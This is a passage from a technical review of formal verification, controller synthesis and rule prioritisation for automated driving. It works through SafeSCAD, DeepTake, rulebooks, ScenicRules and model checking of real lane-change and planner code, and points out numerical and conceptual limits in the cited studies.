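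The model in the SafeSCAD example has 48 states, which combine three levels of attention, two alerts that can each be on or off, two speeds, and whether the controller is active. The controller's rates are easy to determine. If it takes 500 milliseconds to act, for instance, its rate is 2 per second. The driver's rates are much harder to determine, because the model requires them for every combination of alerts and speed. Calinescu and colleagues suggest estimating them from published studies, controlled experiments and recordings of real drives, but they found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

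They define three measures, none of which can be negative:

- nuisance(a) depends on the active alerts a, and is zero when all of them are off.
- progress(v) depends on the speed level v, and could be the distance the car covers in an hour.
- risk(l, v) depends on the driver's attention level l and the speed level v.

For a journey of length T, the task is to find the controllers with Pareto-optimal trade-offs (no aim can improve without another getting worse) between these objectives:

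minimise R{nuisance}=? [ C≤T ]

maximise R{progress}=? [ C≤T ]

minimise R{risk}=? [ C≤T ]

R=? is a query for an expected value, and C≤T means the measure accumulates from the start of the journey until time T. The first objective is therefore to minimise the total nuisance the driver can expect over that period.

A controller must specify what to do in 16 situations, one for each combination of alerts and speed when the driver is semi-attentive or inattentive. With eight options in each situation, there are 8¹⁶ (about 280 trillion) possible controllers. The tool EvoChecker searches them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. The probabilistic model checker Storm computes the three expected values for each candidate.

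For a four-hour journey, the search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer. Calinescu and colleagues report a population of 7,000 × 1,000 iterations. If that means seven million checks, each took about 14 microseconds. That is implausibly fast for a model checker, so the search probably made far fewer checks.

Calinescu and colleagues plot the resulting controllers by nuisance, risk and progress, without recommending one. The values Storm computes for each controller are correct for the model, apart from rounding. The search does not prove that these controllers are the best available, because a genetic algorithm examines only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Calinescu and colleagues therefore claim only a close approximation of the Pareto-optimal set.

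Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement here. A controller that never alerts the driver and never slows the car causes no nuisance and makes the most progress possible, so any controller with less risk must be worse on one of those two measures. This controller is therefore always Pareto-optimal, however inattentive the driver becomes. An engineer would have to set an upper limit on risk to exclude it.

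Such a limit is hard to choose because risk here is a score that the engineer assigns to each combination of attention and speed, not the probability of a crash. Calinescu and colleagues also define a risk for the emergency stop, but their published set of states does not include a stopped car, so the model can't show how many emergency stops a controller would prevent, although fewer stops are one of the main benefits they expect.

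### When drivers get used to the alerts

People tend to respond less to a signal that they have heard many times, an effect called habituation. Suppose that the invented driver's rate of return under alerts starts at 2 per minute, and that each alert removes a tenth of the improvement that is left. After k alerts the rate is:

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9^k

With one alert for each lapse, the benefit fades during a single drive:

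| Alerts so far | Time into the drive | Rate of return per minute | Share of time inattentive at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.8% |
| 10 | about 1 h 50 min | 1.02 | 8.9% |
| 20 | about 3 h 40 min | 0.68 | 12.8% |

The 5% figure thus describes the start of the journey, when the driver is least likely to need help. She may also come to rely on the alerts and stop watching the road. If she then loses attention 0.4 times per minute instead of 0.1, even perfectly working alerts leave the share at 0.4 / 2.4, or 17%, the same as without alerts.

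The nuisance objective offers some protection against habituation, since it favours controllers that give fewer alerts. Calinescu and colleagues also propose updating the rates from a driver's own data and searching for a new controller when the rates change significantly. This would detect habituation only after the alerts had lost some of their effect. Each new model would still assume constant rates, so the search could not account for how skipping an alert now would make a later one more effective.

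As with Eiras's assistant, the model could represent this change only if its state included the driver's experience. With four levels of habituation, the SafeSCAD example would grow from 48 states to 192, which is still tiny for a model checker. If the controller could respond to the habituation level, the number of possible controllers would rise to 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

### DeepTake: how accurate is the predictor?

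The Markov model also assumes that the controller knows the driver's true level of attention, but in the car the controller has only DeepTake's predictions. DeepTake uses the ten seconds of data before a takeover request and a questionnaire the driver fills in beforehand. It is a small network with three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units. It classifies takeover times as under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or longer. To estimate takeover quality, it predicts how far the car will move sideways as the driver steers round an obstacle.

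Pakdamanian and colleagues report that their network predicts whether the driver responds with 96% accuracy, the class of takeover time with 93% and takeover quality with 83%. The best of the six other methods they tried reached 92%, 73% and 82%, so the network's clearest advantage is in predicting takeover time. Its accuracy on that task dropped to 77% when they used five classes of takeover time instead of three.

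The data came from 17 people aged 18 to 30, who sat at a desk with a monitor and a gaming wheel. Each went through 45 incidents, in which the car warned of a real hazard, gave a false alarm, or failed to warn of a hazard. The study's roughly two million observations are readings from only 765 incidents. Half of the alarms were false, and participants were told to stay attentive because they were responsible for safety at all times, so they may have behaved quite differently from someone who is allowed to watch a film and has learned to trust the car. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple simulator may have influenced behaviour and that the network still needs testing on real-world data.

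Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake's accuracy sufficient because the car can always stop safely by itself. If that is true, a wrong prediction leads to a needless alert or an avoidable stop, not a collision. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a safety case would depend on the emergency stop, and DeepTake would mainly help make such stops rarer.

The network's errors also weaken the Markov model's result. If the network missed one lapse in ten, the invented driver would recover from the missed lapses at a rate of 0.5 per minute instead of 2, and her share of inattentive time would rise from 4.8% to 6.1%. A model can include such errors. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses measurements of a neural network's uncertainty to synthesise a robot's controller, and synthesises a new one when the network changes. SafeSCAD could do the same, although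 measuring the uncertainty would require drivers whose true state of attention is known.

### What verification of DeepTake covers

Researchers have also applied formal verification to the network itself. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe how the tool Marabou can prove that small changes to an input leave the prediction the same. This property is called local robustness. If f is the network, x a recorded input and δ the size of the permitted change, it requires the following for every input x′:

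‖x′ − x‖ < δ → f(x′) = f(x)

The double bars stand for the distance between two inputs. Marabou either proves the statement or finds a nearby input that changes the prediction. It can also vary one input at a time, such as a heart-rate reading, to test how strongly the prediction depends on that input. Pakdamanian and colleagues report using Marabou to analyse DeepTake's robustness and its sensitivity to individual inputs.

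A robust network is not necessarily accurate. A network that labelled every driver "fast" would be robust, because no change to the input could alter its output, but it would be wrong about every slow driver. More realistically, a driver may look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Her gaze data may closely resemble those of an attentive driver, and the network may then classify her as fast for every input in the neighbourhood. Marabou would confirm that this prediction is stable, but it would take an experiment to show that the prediction is wrong.

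A weaker property, targeted robustness, requires only that no input near a given one receives a particular label. Grese and Pasareanu's example is a proof that no change within the permitted distance can turn an input's label from "fast" to "slow". In SafeSCAD, that mistake would cause a needless alert, but labelling a slow driver "fast" is more dangerous because the driver may get no alert. A developer should therefore check that such changes cannot cause a slow driver's input to be labelled "fast".

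Proofs about single inputs cover only small regions, so Grese and Pasareanu also group recorded inputs with the same label and verify a larger region around the centre of each group. Software could check whether the current input lies inside one of these regions while the car drives. Calinescu and colleagues plan to use the robustness results in this way, lowering the estimate of the driver's attention when the sensor data fall outside the verified regions. This is sensible because it makes the car more cautious where the network is unstable, but it does not help with a daydreaming driver, whose data may lie well inside a verified region.

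### Learning a driver model from a simulation

SafeSCAD needs someone to decide in advance which states a driver can be in. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use an algorithm to work out the states instead. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, machines whose software shares control with a person. The goal is to determine when a car should leave the driver alone, give her a hint or override her.

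They start from a simulated driver that follows another car along a single lane, built in ACT-R, the cognitive architecture that Eiras also used. The learning algorithm, L*, feeds the simulated driver sequences of time headways, each at one of four levels, and records its accelerations and the mental steps behind them. If the driver's later responses are the same after two sequences, L* treats both as leading to the same state. It compares the learned model with the simulated driver on random sequences and refines the model whenever their responses differ. The final model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

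The next step treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver. The model checker UPPAAL looks for a strategy that achieves the automation's objective whatever the other side does. The strategy switches among three modes:

- In nominal mode, the car applies the driver's chosen acceleration unchanged.
- In advisory mode, it gives a hint, and the simulated driver checks the headway again.
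- In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes, with an acceleration between −3 and −1 m/s².

The choice of mode depends on the headway and the time to collision, for which Hajnorouzi and colleagues give 1.5 and 2 seconds as example thresholds. UPPAAL found a strategy for this condition:

¬( follower ≥ leader ) W ( follower ≥ destination )

The letters stand for positions along the road, and W is "weak until". The follower must stay behind the leader until it reaches its destination, or forever if it never arrives. A car that stops permanently or drives a metre behind the leader satisfies the condition. The condition also omits another stated objective, that the car should not intervene without a hazard.

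Hajnorouzi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds provided the human behaves as the learned model does. That model is deterministic, so the strategy is guaranteed to win against a driver who always responds the same way to the same sequence of headways, although the variability of human behaviour motivated the research. The lead vehicle also follows a predefined pattern of motion, so the guarantee does not cover a lead vehicle that brakes harder than expected.

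In nominal mode, the car should apply the acceleration the driver chooses, but in the published simulation excerpt it applies a different one in two of the three nominal rows. In a row where the car gives a hint, the driver chooses −3 and the car applies +1, so it speeds up when she wants to brake. The columns may record slightly different moments, which would explain these mismatches. If they do not, the simulation does not implement the strategy as described.

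Hajnorouzi and colleagues also designed a loop to find gaps in the learned model. It runs the strategy against the full ACT-R driver and returns any failures to L*, which then refines the model. They did not apply the loop in the case study, and they tested the strategy only in simulation, without human participants. The loop would show whether 13 states are enough to represent the simulated driver, but not whether that driver is realistic.

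## Ranking safety, traffic law, courtesy and comfort

SafeSCAD's search produces a set of controllers that balance nuisance, progress and risk differently, and an engineer can choose among them without time pressure. A driving agent has to resolve such conflicts while driving, and may have to choose between braking hard, crossing a solid line and passing too close to a cyclist, each of which breaks a different rule. The usual method is to multiply each violation by a weight, add up the results and choose the plan with the lowest total.

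Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and should leave 1.5 metres when passing. It can brake and wait, which causes 12 units of discomfort, or pass smoothly at 0.6 metres. Each unit of discomfort adds 1 to the total. The table compares two possible weights for each metre of missing clearance.

| Plan | Missing clearance | Discomfort | Total with weight 10 | Total with weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
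| Brake and wait | 0 m | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 m | 0 | 9 | 18 |

If the cyclist's safety has a weight of 10, the car squeezes past because the passengers' comfort outweighs it. Doubling the weight fixes this case, but not one in which waiting requires braking several times and adds 20 units of discomfort. If discomfort can add up without limit, no fixed weight is large enough for every case. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) adds that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often require engineers to convert different quantities to a common scale.

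### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, replaced the weights with a priority order. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars that belonged to the supplier Aptiv. In their formalism, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score:

r : Ξ → ℝ≥0

Ξ is the set of outcomes, each of which includes the movements of all road users. Each rule assigns a score to every outcome, where 0 means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations. A rulebook is a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is a preorder on R. That is, r ≤ r for every rule r, and if r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₃, then r₁ ≤ r₃. Two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked relative to each other.

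The order of the rules determines an order of the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds for every rule r:

r(x) > r(y) → there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If clearance ranks above comfort, waiting behind the cyclist is better than squeezing past, whether waiting adds 12 units of discomfort or 12,000. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same.

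Leaving two rules unranked gives developers some freedom. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can pass an obstacle closely within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, either action is acceptable. The car must cross the boundary if clearance ranks higher and stay in its lane if lane keeping does.

If two rules have equal rank and one plan is better on the first while another is better on the second, developers still need to combine the rules, for example in a weighted sum. These weights apply only within a rank, so they cannot make comfort outweigh a higher-ranked safety rule.

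### ScenicRules

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used rulebooks to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests for driving software. They collected 19 objectives from earlier research and wrote each as a formula or a quantity to minimise. Since 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups:

1. Safety-critical rules directly affect the safety of road users.
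2. Road-compliance rules keep the car on the parts of the road where it belongs.
3. Safety-enhancing rules, such as keeping clear of other vehicles, make traffic safer and smoother.
4. Social-interpretability rules make the car predictable to others.
5. Precautionary rules reduce risks that may arise later.
6. Progress and passenger comfort, which are separate groups, have the lowest priority.

Chang and colleagues chose this order themselves and present it only as a baseline. For an ambulance on duty, they suggest ranking progress above road compliance. In dense traffic, where hesitation confuses other people, predictability could move up. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. This put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, which is the wrong choice under the baseline order.

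The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, all with two other vehicles and half with a pedestrian as well. An algorithm chose them to cover a wide range of manoeuvres and positions. Another 27 scenarios come from collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned summaries of these reports into programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic situations, and people made minor corrections. A Scenic program gives ranges of values, such as a speed between 7 and 10 m/s, so one program describes many concrete situations.

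Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving systems in the simulator MetaDrive. One follows a given path by fixed rules, and the other learned to drive by trial and error. Each system completed 6,810 runs, 30 per scenario. The score in the last column, explained below, ranges from 0 for no violations to 1 for violating every rule.

| Scenarios | System | Runs with a violation | Mean error value |
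|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The rule-based system did slightly better in common scenarios, but in near-accidents the learned system's error value was about half that of the rule-based system or less. A run counts toward the high percentages if it breaks any one rule, so they do not mean that nearly every run was dangerous. The test program also uses each result to look for worse cases, so the percentages are not the systems' rates in ordinary traffic. The results show that the benchmark finds failures but provide little evidence about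 more advanced driving software.

### The error value

The error value is the sum of the weights of all violated rules, where each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ and m is the number of rules ranked below it. In Chang and colleagues' example, "no collision" has three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule has two rules below it, so its weight is 2² = 4. Two equally ranked rules at the bottom, one of them clearance on the right, have a weight of 2⁰ = 1 each. A run that violates "no collision" and clearance on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9.

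The powers of two ensure that one violation outweighs all those ranked below it. In the example, the three lower rules add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is less than 8. In general, the m rules below a given rule can weigh at most:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1

This is always less than 2ᵐ. Ties can only lower the sum.

However, the error value ignores severity. A car that hits another at 5 km/h and also passes too close on the right scores 9. A car that breaks only the collision rule, but at 50 km/h, gets a better score of 8, even though it has 100 times as much kinetic energy at the same mass. The benchmark measures severity separately, but a developer who reports only the error value leaves this information out. For a collision with a pedestrian, for example, the severity measure adds the energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian gains.

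The weights can also create priorities that nobody chose. If a rulebook does not rank two rules against each other, the one with more rules below it still gets the larger weight. Adding three comfort rules below only one of the two would multiply that rule's weight by eight.

### Comfort and courtesy as formulas

ScenicRules has three comfort objectives, which minimise the following sums over all time steps t:

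Σ |a(t) − a(t−1)|, Σ |a_long(t)| and Σ |a_lat(t)|

Here a is the car's acceleration, and a_long and a_lat are its components along and across the direction of travel. The first sum is meant to measure jerk, but it does not depend on how suddenly the acceleration changes. Suppose a car brakes to a stop from 16 m/s, with ten time steps a second. If its deceleration rises to 2 m/s² and later falls to zero, the changes add up to 4, whether the rise takes a tenth of a second or a full second.

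The second sum has a similar flaw. It is 160 both for braking at 2 m/s² over 80 steps (80 × 2) and for an emergency stop at 8 m/s² over 20 steps (20 × 8). The first sum is different for the two stops, 4 and 16, so in this case it measures peak braking. A limit on the largest jerk, like the one in the crossing example, would capture a sudden jolt better.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) instead squares the amount by which braking exceeds a comfortable rate. If that rate is 1 m/s², braking at 4.5 m/s² gives a penalty of 3.5² = 12.25. Squaring penalises hard braking heavily but again leaves out how suddenly the braking begins.

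Courtesy is harder to formalise because it concerns the effect on someone else. A first attempt might require that after the car merges, the driver behind does not brake harder than 2 m/s² for the next 3 seconds:

G ( merge → G[0,3 s] ( a_rear ≥ −2 ) )

A runtime monitor could check this formula, but the result depends partly on the other driver. She may brake hard because a deer has appeared, which breaks the rule through no fault of the automated car. Or she may swerve instead of braking, which leaves the rule intact. It is therefore better to limit the braking that the merge makes necessary:

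(v_rear − v_merge)² / 2(d − d₀) ≤ 2

Here v_rear and v_merge are the speeds of the two cars, d is the gap between them, and d₀ is the gap that should remain once their speeds match. If the car merges at 20 m/s, 10 metres in front of one doing 25 m/s, the driver behind must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, and at exactly that rate the gap shrinks to zero. To keep a gap of 5 metres, she must brake at 2.5 m/s², which exceeds the limit. The formula assumes that she reacts instantly, so a usable version would have to allow for her reaction time.

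None of the 19 objectives in ScenicRules measures how hard the car forces others to brake. The closest is a rule that the car must slow down enough to acknowledge a pedestrian or cyclist if it is approaching them fast and will come too close. Early braking is a sensible proxy for letting a pedestrian know that the car has detected her, although she may not notice the braking.

### Agreement with people's judgements

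Chang and colleagues tested the rules and their order on Reasonable Crowd, a dataset of 92 scenarios in which people compared pairs of trajectories. The baseline rulebook agreed with the crowd's preference for 80.9% of pairs, and adjusting thresholds such as the minimum clearance raised this to 81.8%. Three models from an earlier study of the same data reached between 78.4% and 82.3%. Individual annotators typically agreed with the crowd about 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the rulebook.

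This result provides no support for the comfort formulas, because Chang and colleagues left out comfort and progress due to limitations in the dataset. They argue that including these rules would not have reduced the agreement, since they rank lowest. That is reasonable, because the lowest rules only break ties, but it doesn't show that the formulas match how passengers feel. The simulator ratings collected by De Winkel and colleagues are better suited to testing that. Testing a courtesy formula would require similar ratings from drivers who had another car merge in front of them.

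The comparison also showed that the order was wrong in one case. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the baseline favoured swerving to restore clearance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Moving predictability above clearance fixed this, but a rule that accounted for responsibility might have fixed it without changing the order.

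Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 86%. An exhaustive search found no better way to order the groups with safety-critical rules fixed at the top, so the remaining 14% disagreement must come from the formulas, the way Chang and colleagues grouped the rules, or inconsistency among the annotators. The 86% may be too high, because Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the orders on the same preferences.

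Small changes to a rule's formula can matter as much as the order of the rules. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs. Redefining which vehicles count as in front, left or right changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the outcome for 251 pairs. If passengers were told which rule determined the car's choice, a minor software change could therefore alter the explanation they received for the same behaviour.

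### Risk-aware rulebooks

An ordinary rulebook compares outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebook therefore treats the violation of each rule as a random quantity. It summarises that quantity with a risk measure ρ, such as the average or the worst case, and subtracts a tolerated amount γ:

r_risk(τ) = max { ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0 }

Here τ is the car's planned trajectory, and r_τ is the uncertain amount by which τ violates rule r. Each rule can have its own risk measure and threshold. All plans whose risk is below a rule's threshold count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide among them.

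In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead, one of whom might step into the road. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority in the rulebook, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. The square of the impact speed measures the severity of a collision.

| Plan | Probability of a collision | Impact speed squared | Average severity | Other violations |
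|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | Flow 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 | Flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Keep speed and move over by 1 m | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping 1 |

In this example, slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is yielding and step out. The probabilities are illustrative, and the plans do not react to the pedestrian, whereas a real car would brake harder once someone stepped out. Still, a model of the car alone would miss the effect of slowing down on pedestrians' behavior.

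Any of the four plans can be best under the same rule order, depending on the risk measure and thresholds. If a collision probability of 0.001 is acceptable, the car should keep its speed. If no collision risk is acceptable, it should brake to a stop, or move over if a deviation of 1 metre is tolerable. If the risk measure is the worst case and the threshold for impact speed squared is at least 175 but below 225, it should slow down gently. Under such a threshold, hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h is acceptable. This is much easier to see in km/h, so anyone reviewing a risk-aware rulebook should ask for its thresholds in everyday units.

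### Lexicographic planning with severity levels

A strict priority order can also be too sensitive to small differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one plan has a violation of 3.005 on the most important rule and 100 on the next, while another has 3.006 and 2. The first plan ranks higher because of the 0.001 difference, no matter how much worse it is on the second rule. They therefore sort violations into levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a higher one.

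The levels also make it possible to express the whole order as a single number. In their example, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The score is:

s = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

A plan that passes the obstacle and soon returns to its lane has levels 0, 1 and 1 and scores 5. One that stays in the lane but makes little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0 and scores 20. A plan that ends in a collision has levels 1, 4 and 0 and scores 48. Unlike in the weighted sum from the cyclist example, a minor aim cannot outweigh a major one here, because the lane term never exceeds 3 and the two lower terms together never exceed 4 × 6 + 3 = 27. The error value of ScenicRules uses the same idea, with only one level of violation per rule.

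Grouping violations into levels also has drawbacks. Two nearly equal violations count as different if they fall on either side of a boundary, while two that differ more count as equal if they fall within the same level. A lower-ranked rule may then favor the option with the worse violation. In their traffic experiments, Halder and colleagues used 31 levels of violation for ten of their twelve rules, but only one for collisions. Their planner therefore also does not distinguish a slight bump from a severe crash, although they note that more levels are possible.

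The planner generates many random sequences of steering and acceleration, then searches around the best one. Over 1,750 simulated scenarios, it took 0.38 seconds on average. The standard method of optimising one rule after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. The new planner's average time is still longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time step. It also treats other road users as moving at constant velocity, so it cannot plan for a pedestrian who is about to turn towards the road.

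Because such a planner breaks rules by design, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic verification system approve each manoeuvre. Without approval, the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Scores, optimal plans and proofs

A benchmark score describes only the simulated trajectories. Even if a system had completed all 6,810 ScenicRules runs without a violation, the next run could still have ended in a collision.

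A plan is optimal only relative to the other plans available in a model. Wongpiromsarn defines a plan as optimal if no other plan is strictly better, so an optimal plan may still violate a safety rule when every alternative is as bad or worse. A planner may also fail to find the optimal plan. Halder and colleagues prove that their score orders all trajectories exactly as their severity levels do, but acknowledge that a search with a finite number of samples is not guaranteed to find the best one.

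Formal verification of a driving agent makes a claim about every situation in a model. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, applied it to a BDI agent with a given order of ethical principles. The agent has information about which principles each plan would break. When no plan satisfies them all, it should pick the one with the least serious violations. The researchers used model checking to show that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan that it believes to be available. Their examples concern an uncrewed aircraft, but a similar property for a car might be:

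G ( A mount_kerb → ¬B can_stop )

The car mounts the kerb only if it does not believe it can stop in its lane. The proof takes as given the ethical order and the list of principles each plan would break. If a programmer forgot to record that mounting the kerb endangers pedestrians, the agent could pass the check and still choose a plan that endangers them.

The two approaches could work together, because severity levels make the number of cases finite. With three rules at four levels each, a plan can have 64 sets of levels, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible comparisons between two plans. A model checker could easily confirm that the agent's program ranks the plans as the rulebook requires in every comparison. The program would still depend on predictions to assign the right levels.

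### Who sets the order?

The order of the rules can determine who gets hurt. Censi and colleagues simulated a car driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it. The car cannot brake in time. With a rulebook that treats all collisions alike, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before the impact. With a rulebook that gives priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. A manufacturer worried about liability might prefer the second rulebook, but the people in the vehicles probably would not.

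Censi and colleagues conclude that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. They would leave the remaining details to manufacturers. Their mathematics suits this division because they prove that a manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, combine equally ranked ones or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any strict preference in the original rulebook.

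Wongpiromsarn also suggests that a regulator could supply the rulebook, with designers adding risk measures and thresholds. But in the pedestrian example, those additions alone determine whether the car brakes, swerves or carries on. A regulator that set only the order of the rules would leave that choice to the manufacturer, so it would also need to set at least the tolerated risk of injuring someone.

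Another approach is to learn the priorities from people's preferences, as Chang and colleagues did when they adjusted the order for each scenario. This is attractive for local customs, such as how much room to leave when overtaking, but less suitable for safety, because a majority may prefer behaviour that puts a minority at risk. Common practice may also conflict with the law. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway where the limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80 mph.

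*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists traffic law, local culture and consumer expectation as possible sources of rules, but consumers are only some of the people affected. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its passengers might want it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians might expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. Salem and colleagues ask developers to reconcile these expectations and record the assumptions behind the result. An authority or a pedestrian's lawyer can then see what the developers chose and challenge it, though the record does not make the choice fair.

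## Verifying the code of real driving software

Researchers wrote most of the driving agents described so far in a form that suited a verification tool. Dennis and colleagues, for example, could check a BDI agent's own code because their model checker runs programs in the agent's language. Carmakers write driving software in MATLAB, C or C++, usually without planning to verify it, and they keep changing it. An engineer can verify such software by describing it in a model, which may differ from the code, or by checking the code itself, which may be too complicated for the tool. Either way, the proof needs assumptions about the road.

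### A lane change to the wrong side

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, examined a MATLAB module under development at the company Zenuity. A planner above the module requests a lane change to the left or right. The module steps through the stages of the manoeuvre, sets the indicator and sends commands to the path planner below. The requirement was that the car always move to the side it has indicated. An earlier study had found a related fault in which the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left.

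Selvaraj and colleagues applied three methods to this requirement. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, describes both the system and its specification as state machines. They wrote the requirement as a machine that gets stuck if the car completes a lane change on the wrong side, and the tool Supremica searched for a way to reach that point. For model checking, they described the module in the specification language TLA+ and checked this condition in every reachable state:

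¬( state = finished ∧ indicated side ≠ actual side )

The third method was deductive verification, which is theorem proving applied to program code. They rewrote the module in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that supports proofs, and gave its procedures contracts. A contract states what must be true before a procedure runs and after it finishes.

| | Supremica | TLA+ | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
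| Written by hand | State machine with 76 locations and 20 variables | 250 lines with 20 variables | New version of the program, with contracts |
| Result | Violation after 43 events | Violation after 5 steps | Most contracts proved, but not the requirement |

Supremica needed less than a second for a combined model with 1,522,117 reachable states. SPARK's failure was inconclusive, because an unproved contract can mean either that the program is wrong or that the tool needs more detailed contracts. A contract can also easily be too weak. One in the paper requires a procedure to store the requested direction and leave the module in state A or B, so a procedure that stored every request but never moved on to state B would satisfy it.

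The methods also give different kinds of assurance. An engineer can compare a counterexample from Supremica or TLA+ with the MATLAB code, so a mistake in the model leads at worst to a false alarm. If the tools had found nothing, that result would have depended on the accuracy of two manual translations. SPARK analyses program text and can also rule out crashes such as division by zero, but here it checked a rewritten program. None of the three methods checked the MATLAB code directly, and Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that no single one is enough to prove the module correct. They recommend Supremica and TLA+ for system and software design, and SPARK for individual program units. Since they already knew of the wrong-side fault, the study provides little evidence of how well the methods find unknown faults.

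The requirement comes close to a human-factor objective, because an indicator lets other drivers anticipate a lane change. However, Selvaraj and colleagues treat it as a safety requirement and check it only when the lane change is complete. A car would pass if it drifted to the wrong side and turned back before finishing, or if it switched on its indicator while already crossing the line. A specification of predictability would also need a minimum time between the signal and the movement.

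### Generating the model from C++

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues present tools that automatically translate C++ code into a model for the model checker nuXmv. They applied the tools to a motorway system that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. The tools translate more than 1,000 lines of the system's behaviour planner, the driving agent that chooses manoeuvres. These lines determine when to move to a faster lane. Developers only add comments that link the program's variables to a separate model of the traffic.

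The traffic model has three straight lanes and moves in steps of one second. Other cars may accelerate at any whole-number rate from −8 to 6 m/s², change lanes, or abandon a lane change halfway. The model excludes situations in which the automated car could not avoid a collision even by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². The property to be verified is that the car never hits a vehicle in front of it.

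The model checker found two faults in the planner. In the first, the planner tracks only the nearest vehicle ahead in each lane. When that vehicle pulls out and speeds up, the automated car accelerates too, although a car further ahead is braking hard. In the second, the planner ignores cars two lanes away. The automated car indicates, waits two seconds and moves into the middle lane just as another car arrives there from the far side.

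König and colleagues replayed both counterexamples in a simulator with the full driving software, which confirmed that the faults were real. If the model checker finds no collision, no similar test can confirm that proof. It holds only if the translation is correct and the traffic model includes everything dangerous that real traffic can do. They therefore designed the traffic model to exaggerate danger, but had not investigated how well it does so. The one-second steps raise a further doubt, because two cars whose speeds differ by 20 m/s move 20 metres relative to each other in that time. A check that only compares positions at each step could therefore miss a collision between steps.

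They proved the property only for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, after correcting both of its faults. The property does not express a human-factor objective. A planner could satisfy it and still cut in a metre ahead of another car, forcing the other driver to brake.

### From a requirement to an assertion

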